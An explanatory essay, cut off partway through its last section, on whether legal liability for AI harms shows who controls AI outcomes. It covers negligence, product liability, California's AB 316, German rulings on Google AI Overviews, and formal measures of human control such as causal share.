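# Does Legal Answerability Show Who Controls AI-Driven Outcomes?

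## What does it mean to answer for an outcome, and what does it mean to control it?

To be legally answerable for what an AI system does is to have to account for it to a court or regulator. When a system refuses a loan, makes a ruinous trade or destroys someone's data, lawyers can usually name a person or company that is answerable. Someone controls the outcome if they could have made it different. Answerability and control often go together, and many people take the existence of a defendant as evidence that a human is still in charge.

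Answering for an outcome can be separate from controlling it, as an invented loan refusal shows. A software vendor built a model that turns an applicant's financial history into a score. A bank bought the model and set the cut-off at 620. A woman applies for an £8,000 loan and scores 611. A loan officer sees the score and the word "decline" on a screen, clicks "approve recommendation", and the refusal goes out. The woman thinks the bank has discriminated against her, and she can sue it without knowing who designed the model or whether the officer opened her file.

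Who was responsible? Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and separate four senses of the word:

- Having a role. The vendor had to build a sound model, the bank had to lend lawfully, and the officer had to review the file. These tasks and duties exist before anything goes wrong.
- Causing the outcome. A cause, on this account, is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The model, the cut-off and the click all pass that test, and so does the woman's own credit history.
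- Being to blame. This takes more: the person caused the outcome voluntarily, could reasonably have foreseen it, and fell short of a duty or of the care that others could expect.
- Being liable. If a court finds the refusal unlawful, the bank pays.

Even if the officer had no real choice about clicking, the click is a cause because no refusal would have gone out without it. Porter and colleagues warn against inferring one sense of responsibility from another, and in particular against assuming that the person nearest to a harm should pay for it.

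### Answerable, liable, in control

A person is legally answerable for an outcome if a court or regulator can call them to account for it, whether or not they are found liable. A person is liable if they have a legal obligation to pay, repair the harm or undergo punishment. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an essay on criminal law, explains the difference with the example of a car owner who comes home to find the car damaged and a driver who admits hitting it. The owner can demand an explanation at once but should hold back blame, since the driver may have swerved to miss a child, or the steering may have failed despite careful maintenance. The driver is liable only if the explanation is inadequate. Britain's Food Safety Act 1990 works the same way. A shopkeeper must answer once prosecutors prove that she sold unsafe food, but she escapes conviction if she proves that she took all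 reasonable precautions.

The essay uses "answerability" a little more narrowly than the law does, for people whose actions were really their own. In the essay's sense, a driver who lost consciousness in an unforeseeable fit would have nothing to answer for. He would still be answerable in the legal sense, because a court can summon him to explain what happened.

Causal control is the ability to change an outcome by one's own informed choice, and to do so reliably. The idea draws on Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who set out what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of an AI system: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, and command of one's own actions. (They add fitting intentions, which control does not require. A saboteur can be in perfect control.)

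Each requirement rules out something that can look like control. A stop button that does nothing gives its user only a "pseudo-option". A loan officer who can reverse a refusal but can't see the reasons behind the score doesn't know when to reverse it. Someone monitoring a fleet of driverless cars may have a working button and good information but still fail to step in on time, because the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds practical conditions, such as whether staff are allowed to intervene and whether intervening is feasible in the time available. Control therefore comes in degrees, and researchers have proposed formal measures of it.

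It also matters when people exercise control. They can shape what an AI system does at three points of control: its design, its settings and limits, and the moment of action. In the loan example, these belong to different people. The vendor chose the data and the formula, perhaps two years before the woman applied. The bank chose the cutoff of 620. The officer could act only in the last few seconds. The vendor and the bank could change the outcome for thousands of applicants, but neither was considering her in particular. The officer was, but may have had the least power to help her. So someone may have been able to change the rule even if no one could have changed the decision in her case.

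The vendor is usually called the developer, the company that builds or trains the AI system, and the bank is called the deployer, the company or person that puts it to use. The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" in this way. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use the word only for intermediary firms that adapt a developer's model for a particular purpose before the final user receives it. They also point out that no party in this chain fully understands how the system works. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and users know their own purposes but may never hear of the weaknesses. A party can therefore be able to prevent a harm but lack the information to do so deliberately.

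An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or money. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the user sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it, which can include recruiting other AI systems and making payments. If the bank handed its lending to an agent, there might be no officer and no click, and any control people had would come from the agent's design, settings and limits. They might also struggle to find out afterwards what happened. In an interview for Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that spreads one task over thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

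### The inference from liability to control

Someone who watches the woman sue the bank might conclude that humans still run lending. At its strongest the reasoning goes like this:

1. The law attaches liability to whoever could have acted otherwise.
2. A human or a company is always liable for what an AI system does.
3. So a human is in control of what the AI system does.

The link between liability and the ability to act otherwise has respectable support. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me?*, says Hart's account rests on the commonplace idea that a responsible person must have had the capacity to do otherwise. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, gives Hart's two conditions as the capacity to understand the considerations that bear on an action and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour. These are close to the knowledge and self-command in causal control. Another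 argument, based on fairness, is that a state that respects freedom should punish only people who had a fair opportunity to avoid punishment.

Liability may even shift as control shifts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of barristers, lawyers and academics led by a senior judge, published a non-binding statement on how English private law treats AI harms. The law firm Pinsent Masons concludes from it that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. On that view, when a person's click no longer controls the outcome, liability shifts back towards the design stage, where people still had some control.

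However, Hart's principle and the fairness argument are better guides to when liability is just than to when legislators and courts impose it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* presents the fairness argument partly to condemn laws that violate it. Under a British statute of 1964, someone who reasonably mistook a packet of illegal drugs for baking powder was still guilty of possession. This is strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. Private law has its own versions. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce thinks that a hospital, which owes its patients a duty of safe treatment that it cannot delegate, would probably be liable for harm caused by an AI system even if it had not been negligent in allowing the system's use. The Taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous" and still expects existing law to cope, so it evidently does not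 think that liability requires proof that somebody was controlling the system.

An AI system is not a legal person, so courts can hold only people and organisations liable for the harm it does. This does not mean that someone is always liable. Porter and colleagues make this point against a UNESCO recommendation that ethical responsibility and liability should "always" be attributable to people with a role in the system's life cycle. A system may do harm through behaviour that nobody expected, even if none of those people did anything wrong.

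There may also be no identifiable person to answer for the harm an AI system causes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that no technical obstacle prevents someone from setting up an AI system to trade shares through bank accounts it controls, and asks what happens when such a system causes harm and has no identifiable owner. According to Farrar, Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues borrow a distinction from medieval English animal law between dogs, which had owners who could answer for them, and wolves, which were dangerous and beyond human control. Their AI "wolves" are still largely in the future. The possibility undermines the claim that someone can always be found to answer for an outcome, but it has little bearing on an ordinary bank loan.

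Even if both premises were true, they would often identify a company, while the conclusion is about a human. Porter and colleagues treat a company's agency as the sum of its members' agency, so a company that controls an outcome ought to contain people who do, but someone would still have to find them. "Could have acted otherwise" can also be read broadly. The bank had a real choice about whether to buy the model, and some philosophers trace responsibility for unforeseen results back to whoever voluntarily took the risk of deploying the system. This may well be a good reason to make the bank pay, but it is a weaker reason to say that the bank controlled what happened to this applicant. A gambler likewise chooses to bet but doesn't control the dice. Much of the disagreement about AI and control is about how far choosing to use a system counts as controlling its results.

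### Two mismatches

The inference from answerability to control can fail because a party can be legally answerable for an outcome it could not have changed. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* gives an example from English law, which makes it an offence to be "found drunk in any highway". A man is guilty even if police officers carried him there. He had no control at the moment of the offence, but he may have had control earlier, when he decided to drink, and the essay accepts that a conviction might then be fair. Anyone who claims that a party is answerable without control therefore has to say when the party lacked it.

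A party can also have control without answerability, meaning that it could have changed the outcome but cannot be made to answer for it. Suppose a strong swimmer walks past a stranger drowning in a pond. The swimmer could have saved the stranger and only gotten wet, but English law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, so the stranger's family has no claim. France and Germany do punish people who fail to help in an emergency, although the swimmer would have the same control over the outcome in all three countries.

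Both mismatches could arise from the loan. If the bank made the officer take the blame, someone who had only a few seconds and a bare score to go on would be answering for the result, while the vendor whose formula produced the 611 might never appear in the case. Porter and colleagues call a person in the officer's position a "liability sink": the nearest human, often the easiest to sue, absorbs liability that others should share. Their real example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later received a criminal sentence, but she fits the term less neatly because she had been negligent and so was hardly powerless. Failings in Uber's safety culture and engineering had also contributed to the death, but prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable, and it settled the family's civil claim out of court.

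### Who relies on the inference

Officials and companies infer control from legal answerability when they argue that delegation to AI remains within bounds. Naming a responsible executive is a convenient way to answer concerns that AI has taken over. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has compared AI agents to tools that do what someone tells them. British financial firms have told their regulator that accountability should stay with senior managers, who would exercise it through systems, controls and oversight.

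Critics tend to reason in the other direction, from control to answerability. They argue that because nobody fully controls these systems, nobody can fairly answer for them, and so delegation has gone too far. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the argument to Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Matthias held that when manufacturers cannot foresee what a learning machine will do, society must either ban the machine or accept harms for which no one is responsible. Reed and colleagues take a more moderate view. They think regulators can keep holding firms responsible, but that it may become unworkable to do so on the assumption that people foresee and control the risks.

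The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) treats liability and control as separable, whereas defenders and critics of this kind both believe that neither exists without the other. The FCA's *Mills Review* (2026), a study of AI in retail finance, describes five human roles, from the operator who uses AI as a tool to the observer who monitors a system while it acts within agreed boundaries. The loan officer formally belongs to the middle level, where the AI recommends and the human decides. An officer who approves every recommendation unread has moved closer to the next level, where the AI prepares the action and a human authorises it. According to the review, meaningful human control is likely to be hard to show in the observer role, yet accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and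 May, highlights the review's statement that firms and individuals stay accountable for outcomes even where parts of a model's behaviour lie outside their direct control.

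## How does the law choose who answers, and does it look for control?

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue on several legal grounds, each with its own requirements for proof. If every ground required proof that the defendant controlled the outcome, a successful claim would be good evidence of that control. English and American lawyers mostly use five grounds, and often argue two or three in the same case.

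### What a claimant has to prove

Control matters most in negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. In practice, her lawyers must name a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken and that would probably have prevented the harm. This comes close to naming a moment when someone had control, though that moment may have been long before the harm.

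It can be hard to find the moment when someone was careless. In 2015 an assembly robot at a Michigan car-parts plant entered an area it should have stayed out of and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. As Diamantis (2021) describes in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, her husband sued five robotics companies but could not simply allege that one of them had killed her. He had to look for an earlier careless act that had led indirectly to her death.

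Negligence law can also hold people liable when they could not themselves have done better. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. She was liable for an accident that a competent driver would have avoided, even if she was doing her best.

Vicarious liability is liability for what someone else did, usually an employer's liability for an employee's wrong. The claimant must prove that the employee committed the wrong in the course of the job, but not that the employer was careless or could have stopped it. American courts consider control when they decide whether someone is an employee. They ask who chose the worker, who pays, who can dismiss, and who has the power to direct the work. However, this is control over the job in general. Diamantis notes that a company can be liable even for an employee who was disobeying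 its orders.

Vicarious liability also requires a human wrongdoer, and there may not be one when software causes the harm. In an example Diamantis gives, there was one. Rival poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace programmed their pricing software to keep their prices in line with each other. The software then ran largely by itself, but the sellers had intended the result, and American prosecutors charged executives with price-fixing. If the software had learned to match prices without anyone intending it, there might have been no guilty employee whose act a court could attribute to the company.

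Product liability is strict, so the claimant only has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her. Defects usually arise during design or manufacture, so any control would lie there. Diamantis points out that many AI systems fall outside American product liability because nobody distributes them commercially. For example, a bank that builds a lending model for its own use has not put a product on the market.

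In contract, liability depends on what a party promised. If the vendor in the loan example had guaranteed the bank that its scores would contain no arithmetical errors, it would be liable even for an error that reasonable testing could not have revealed. If it had promised only to take reasonable care, the bank would have to prove something like negligence. Control comes up more often as an excuse. Many commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which releases a party when events beyond its reasonable control prevent it from performing. The woman who was refused the loan has no contract with the vendor, so she can't sue it in contract.

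Finally, some duties stay with the party that owes them no matter who does the work. The hospital that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would hold liable for its AI system has a duty of this kind. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an independent contractor. The UK Supreme Court decided that the education authority's duty was non-delegable, so it would be liable if the people running the lesson had been negligent, however carefully it had chosen the contractor. One of the court's criteria was the pupil's lack of control over whether the authority did the job itself or gave it to someone else. Statutes can also impose duties that a company cannot pass on to a supplier, although some, like the Food Safety Act, allow a defence of reasonable precautions.

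| Route | What the claimant must prove | Is control part of the proof? | Relevant point of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm as a result | Largely, since there must be a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken | Whichever one the carelessness occurred at |
| Vicarious liability | An employee's wrong in the course of the job | Only control over the employee's work in general | None for the employer; the employee's wrong may occur at any of the three |
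| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | Not usually, though the EU now uses control to decide how long a manufacturer answers for a product | Design, and later software updates |
| Contract | A promise and a breach of it | No, unless the promise was only to take care; lack of control may be an excuse | Depends on the promise |
| Non-delegable duty | A duty on the defendant and a failure by whoever carried it out | Generally not, though some statutes excuse a defendant who took precautions | None for the defendant |

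Only a successful negligence claim, then, provides much evidence about control. Even that shows only that a reasonable person would have taken a precaution, perhaps years before the harm.

### Other reasons for choosing a defendant

One reason to make a company liable is that it profits from the activity. Diamantis regards this as the best answer to the complaint that it is unfair to make employers pay for wrongs they didn't commit. An employer who keeps the gains from other people's work should also bear the losses that work causes. The same argument applies to a bank that saves money by replacing loan officers with a model, even if the model is completely unpredictable.

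Economists of law prefer to ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, and they call that party the least-cost avoider. This test only compares the available parties, so the one it picks may be able to reduce the rate of harm but have no control over a given case. Suppose a lending model wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants a year. The bank could halve that number by spending £50,000 on audits, while the vendor would have to spend £200,000 to do the same. It makes sense to make the bank liable, but 500 applicants a year would still be wrongly refused, and the bank would not know in advance which ones.

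An employee who causes a large loss is often judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages a court would award. Diamantis also mentions that it can be hard to identify the responsible employee. A claim against the company avoids both problems. A claimant who sues the bank instead of the officer may simply want a defendant with money, so her choice is weak evidence of which of them could have changed the decision.

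### When an algorithm's act counts as the company's

Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks vicarious liability has a gap because companies act through algorithms as well as employees, but courts attribute only the employees' acts to the company. This gives companies a reason to automate even when automation is not otherwise worthwhile. Diamantis proposes treating some algorithms as part of the company, without declaring them legal persons. *Algorithms Acting Badly* considers two simple ways to decide which algorithms qualify, then combines them.

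On the control-based account, an algorithm's harm is a company's act if the company had substantial power to prevent it. The relevant powers are the power to design the algorithm, shut it down, modify it and override its decisions. No single power is decisive, but a company with more of them has more control. Indirect power also counts, such as enough economic influence over a supplier to make it change its software. Diamantis focuses on powers because simpler tests, such as who owns the algorithm, would often identify the wrong company. Different companies may design, own, use, host and maintain the same algorithm, and more than one of them could have control.

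This account covers too much. A social media company that designed its platform and can modify it, override it or take it down has every power on the list. But if a user finds a way to steal someone's identity through the platform, Diamantis thinks it would be unfair to blame the company automatically, provided it had exercised its control responsibly.

Under the benefits-based account, the test is instead whether the company claims substantial productive benefits from the algorithm. This fits the idea that profits and losses should go together, but it covers too much. Many businesses benefit greatly from Google's search algorithm, which Google controls, and it would be odd to treat the algorithm's acts as those businesses' own.

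In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes a test for liability based on employment. A company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. If the algorithm then causes harm, the company should be liable as if a human employee had caused it. The bank in the loan example would probably meet the test because it set the cut-off, could switch off or overrule the model, and made money from the lending. The vendor might also meet it if it could still modify the model and earned a fee for each score.

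This is a proposal for courts to adopt, and it requires less than causal control. A company can have all four powers without knowing when to use them. Diamantis accepts that nothing can guarantee that a learning algorithm will obey the law, and lists measures that make harm less likely, including better training data, testing before release, audits and updates. Nearly all of these concern the system's design or its settings and limits. So a company could employ an algorithm, in Diamantis's sense, without having been able to prevent the particular harm. Diamantis could reply that companies cannot perfectly control their human employees either.

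### Statutes that refer to control

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 links criminal liability to control more directly than most laws do. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a vehicle with its self-driving feature engaged and is in a position to control the vehicle, but is not controlling it. With some exceptions, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the definition was to take effect later.

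The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects people who could have intervened. A passenger beside a working steering wheel who happens to be watching the road may be able to prevent a crash, but she is immune if she isn't driving. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which, as Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains, is responsible for the way the vehicle drives. This moves answerability for the driving from the moment of action to the design stage, where someone can do more to affect how the vehicle drives. Here liability follows control, as anyone who infers control from liability assumes it always does. Compensating victims is a separate matter, which an earlier Act of 2018 assigned to insurers, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*.

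The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), also uses the word "control", but in a looser sense. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It will cover products that reach the market after that date. Liability remains strict, and software now counts as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

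A product is within the "manufacturer's control" while the manufacturer can supply software updates for it, whether directly or through someone else. The phrase also covers components and modifications that the manufacturer adds or allows others to add. Several rules depend on it:

- If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the product's manufacturer is liable along with the component's manufacturer, provided that the component went in under the product manufacturer's control. The European Parliament includes this rule in its summary of the directive.
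- A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, that was within its control.
- If another company substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control, that company becomes liable, except for damage from a part it left unchanged. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* sets out this division.

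Control in this sense is the ability to change the product, which is less than the ability to change an outcome by an informed choice. If a manufacturer can send new software to a robot lawnmower, the mower is within the manufacturer's control even when nobody at the company knows it is about to cut through a neighbour's cable. The rule is still sensible, because the manufacturer is often the only party that can correct a fault in thousands of machines at once.

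The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a purely financial loss or discrimination by itself, so it would not help the woman who was refused a loan. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Claimants who rely on fault therefore still have to prove it under national rules, which can be very difficult if the evidence is inside someone else's model.

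### California's ban on blaming the AI

California limits what defendants can argue about their lack of control. AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Since 1 January 2026, they have been barred from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The ban is much more limited than strict liability for AI, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". The plaintiff still has to establish an ordinary legal claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* sets out the state's existing negligence rule, which the bill leaves in place. Under that rule, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The defendant can also present any other affirmative defence, including evidence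 about causation or foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was partly at fault. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy its files, and the agent deletes a client's records. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to delete them. But it can dispute causation by arguing that the records had already been lost in a server failure, or raise comparative fault by arguing that the client gave the agent access to the wrong folder. It can also argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen such behaviour from an agent that had passed thorough tests.

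The foreseeability argument may rely on much the same facts as the forbidden defence. An engineer who testifies that nobody could have predicted the deletion is in effect describing an autonomous system. Judges will have to decide when such evidence is really about foreseeability and when it restates the forbidden defence. The statute clearly rules out excusing the people behind a system just because the system is autonomous, but it does not require courts to find that those people were in control.

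### Two German rulings on Google

Two German courts considered within a few days of each other whether Google must answer for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled first, on 28 May 2026. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for a certain publishing house together with the German word for "scam", and the summary for that search said there were grounds for suspicion. It associated the publisher and a related company with disreputable firms to which they had no connection. None of the web pages Google linked to made that claim.

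German law lets people demand that a "disturber" stop violating their rights, even if the disturber was not at fault. Courts have usually treated search engines as indirect disturbers, which have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as a direct disturber because it regarded the summary as Google's own statement. Its reasoning also rested partly on control, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence the service and its algorithms. Google could also have compared the summary with the pages it was based on, but failed to do so even after the publishers complained.

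Besides control, the court had another reason to hold Google answerable. As PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains, the court worried that the publishers would otherwise have no adequate remedy, because they could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false statements. This reason applies whether or not Google could have prevented the error.

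The court also recognised the limits of Google's control. Google argued that an injunction was unnecessary because the offending text no longer appeared. The court disagreed because the algorithms might produce something similar again, a risk that SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) attributes to the AI's "black box" character. The court held Google answerable partly because it could influence the algorithms, and granted the injunction partly because their output remained unpredictable. These reasons are compatible because Google controlled the design and settings of the service but did not reliably control each sentence the service produced.

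Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction, which awards no damages. German courts impose these fines only for culpable violations, so if a repetition occurred, the question of whether Google could have prevented it might come up again.

On 1 June a Berlin court took a different view of Google's control. A perfume company had complained about summaries that mentioned its brands and linked to sellers of cheaper imitations. According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, the court thought Google had no "decisive influence" over what the answers said and rejected the claim. In the view of the law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the two courts understood search engines in markedly different ways.

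SKW Schwarz argues that the Berlin and Munich rulings may be compatible. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and the summaries stayed close to the search results. The Munich summaries contained made-up claims and gave advice. Both courts asked whether an ordinary user would take the text for Google's own statement. This reading seems the better one, and if it is right, the results depended at least as much on how the summaries looked to users as on who controlled them. Vetrugno goes too far in concluding that "Munich draws the line at control" in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026).

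The law is not yet settled. In mid-June Google was preparing to appeal, as So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Vetrugno expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to consider the issue in an appeal from a court in Hamm, which based a similar duty on unfair-competition law.

### Who pays in the end

Even when the law has chosen a defendant, others may pay most of the damages. Suppose a freight company uses an AI system to manage refrigerated warehouses. The system lets the temperature rise one weekend and ruins a drug manufacturer's stock worth $10 million. The manufacturer sues the freight company, the system's deployer, and wins the full amount.

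The freight company has an insurance policy that covers $6 million. It also has a claim against the developer that supplied the system, but their contract limits the developer's liability to a year's licence fees, which were $200,000. The payments work out as follows:

| Party | What it could control | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Nothing | $6 million |
| Deployer | Settings and limits, and whether staff watched the system | $3.8 million |
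| Developer | Design | $0.2 million |

The insurer pays the most because it accepted the risk in return for a premium, although it had no influence over the system at any of the three points of control. The developer may have been in the best position to prevent the loss, but it pays only 2 per cent of it because of a clause its lawyers wrote before the warehouse installed the system. The drug manufacturer did not agree to that clause, so it might be able to sue the developer directly for negligence and recover more. It has little reason to try, however, once the freight company has paid in full.

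The deployer's $3.8 million also falls on people other than those who chose the temperature limits. Diamantis observes that when a company pays damages, its shareholders, employees and creditors bear the cost, and most of them cannot stop the company from causing the same harm again.

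## How can a person's control over an outcome be measured?

In a negligence case, lawyers ask whether the harm would still have happened if the defendant had taken a precaution. The same counterfactual question, whether acting differently would have changed the outcome, is an obvious way to look for causal control.

The counterfactual test fails when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a bank lends only if two officers, Ali and Beth, both approve, and both refuse. If either had approved, the other's refusal would still have blocked the loan. The test therefore implies that neither officer controlled the refusal, although together they plainly did.

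Porter and colleagues use a definition of a cause that avoids this result. Under it, Ali's and Beth's refusals are both causes, because each belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to block the loan. But the definition doesn't distinguish between large and small contributions.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* treats responsibility as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. If N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make a person's choice decisive, that person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1). Ali's refusal would have been decisive if Beth had approved. That is one change, so Ali's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and Beth's is 1/2 for the same reason.

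Their example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any of the winner's six voters could have reversed the result by switching, so N is 0 and each of the six has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before one more switch could reverse the result, so N is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

Several parties can each have a great deal of control over the same outcome, because these degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total. In the close election, six people each have a degree of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a voter with a block of eight votes and another with a block of three, who both support the winner. The larger voter has a degree of 1, and the smaller voter still has a degree of 1/2, because the three votes would decide the election if the larger voter split the eight evenly. Similarly, a software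 vendor's power over a lending decision need not reduce the bank's.

A person's degree of responsibility depends on the facts, whether or not the person knew them. To allow for ignorance, Chockler and Halpern add a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, illustrates this with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman holding it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The marksman with the live bullets could have spared the prisoner by not firing, but had no way of knowing that and so lacked causal control, which requires an informed choice.

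The graded test is still very easy for a loan officer to pass. An officer who can reverse any recommendation with a click has a degree of responsibility of 1 for every application, even if they never open a file. The formula accounts for what would have happened if the officer had clicked differently, but not for whether the officer was likely to do so.

### The causal share

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, look instead at the pattern of decisions over many cases. If an observer could predict everything an officer decides from the AI's recommendations, the officer is adding nothing. Their 2018 paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turns this idea into a number, which can be called causal share. Causal share is the part of the variation in a decision that the AI's recommendation does not explain, and it counts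 as the human's own. Douer and Meyer found the 1/(N+1) formula too limited because it applies to a known set of actions with a known result, while system designers need to know what a human will contribute on average in future cases.

The causal share relies on entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess a result before seeing it. A result that had a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, one that had a probability of 1/4 carries 2 bits, and one that had a probability of 1/8 carries 3. In general, a result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Entropy is the average surprise:

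H(X) = sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the possible results

Tossing a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while tossing a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because the result is certain.

Let X be the human's decision and Y the AI's recommendation. H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average surprise that remains in the decision for someone who has already seen the recommendation. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the decision and the recommendation taken together. Then:

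causal share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The share is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the decision, and 1 if the recommendation is no help at all in predicting it.

Suppose the loan officer handles 1,000 applications. The model recommends refusing 300 of them, and the officer reverses 6 of those refusals and 7 of the recommended approvals.

| | Officer refuses | Officer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
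| Model recommends refusal | 294 | 6 | 300 |
| Model recommends approval | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Total | 301 | 699 | 1,000 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the entropy of the officer's decisions. A refusal has a probability of 0.301 and carries 1.73 bits of surprise, while an approval has a probability of 0.699 and carries 0.52 bits. The average is 0.88 bits.
2. Find how much surprise remains after seeing the recommendation. The officer reverses 2 per cent of recommended refusals, which leaves 0.14 bits, and 1 per cent of recommended approvals, which leaves 0.08 bits. Since 30 per cent of the recommendations are refusals, the weighted average is 0.099 bits.
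3. Divide 0.099 by 0.88. The causal share is about 11 per cent.

The officer signs all 1,000 decisions but changes 1.3 per cent of the recommendations, a share called the override rate. The causal share is larger because rare events carry a lot of information. It is better used to compare one officer or system with another, and does not mean that the officer decided 110 of the applications.

### What the causal share misses

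An officer can have a high causal share without using any judgement. If the officer had drawn lots to choose which refusals and approvals to reverse, and had reversed the same number of each, the share would still be 11 per cent. An officer who ignored the model and tossed a coin for every applicant would have a share of 100 per cent. All 13 reversals would still count as the officer's even if a manager had ordered them.

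The causal share can also understate a person's control. An officer who reads every file closely and finds that the model was right each time has a causal share of 0, the same as one who approves everything unread. That is correct in the sense that the bank would have sent the same letters without either officer. But control is an ability, and the careful officer would have caught a bad recommendation if there had been one. The bank could tell the two officers apart by planting some wrong recommendations among the files.

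An officer who reversed every recommendation would also have a share of 0, despite an override rate of 100 per cent, because anyone who saw the recommendation could predict the decision perfectly. The two figures are therefore best read together.

A more serious problem for questions of liability is that the calculation counts everything the vendor and the bank decided in advance as part of the machine. Suppose the bank lowers its cut-off from 620 to 600, and the model now recommends 200 refusals instead of 300. If the officer still reverses 2 per cent of recommended refusals and 1 per cent of recommended approvals, the officer's causal share rises slightly, to about 13 per cent. The bank has changed the recommendation for a hundred people, but the calculation gives its choice of cut-off no separate share.

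Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits. Their formula assumes that the person and the system behave in a stable way over time, so it can mislead while an officer is still learning the job or getting tired. It also leaves out how long a decision takes. In their main example, a weapon system picks out targets and a human operator has the final say. The operator's share is the same whether the weapon waits for permission to fire or fires unless the operator aborts, because the operator has the same information and would make the same choice. In practice, an operator with two seconds to abort may well have less control than one whose weapon waits for permission.

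### Rectangles in a laboratory

Their model also predicts how large a person's share would be if that person were perfectly rational and knew how good the system was. If the person and the system have the same priorities, the share depends mainly on which of them is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. Douer and Meyer call this ability detection sensitivity, which is 0 for a person or system that can only guess. In the weapon example, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to 0 once the system is more than three times as sensitive.

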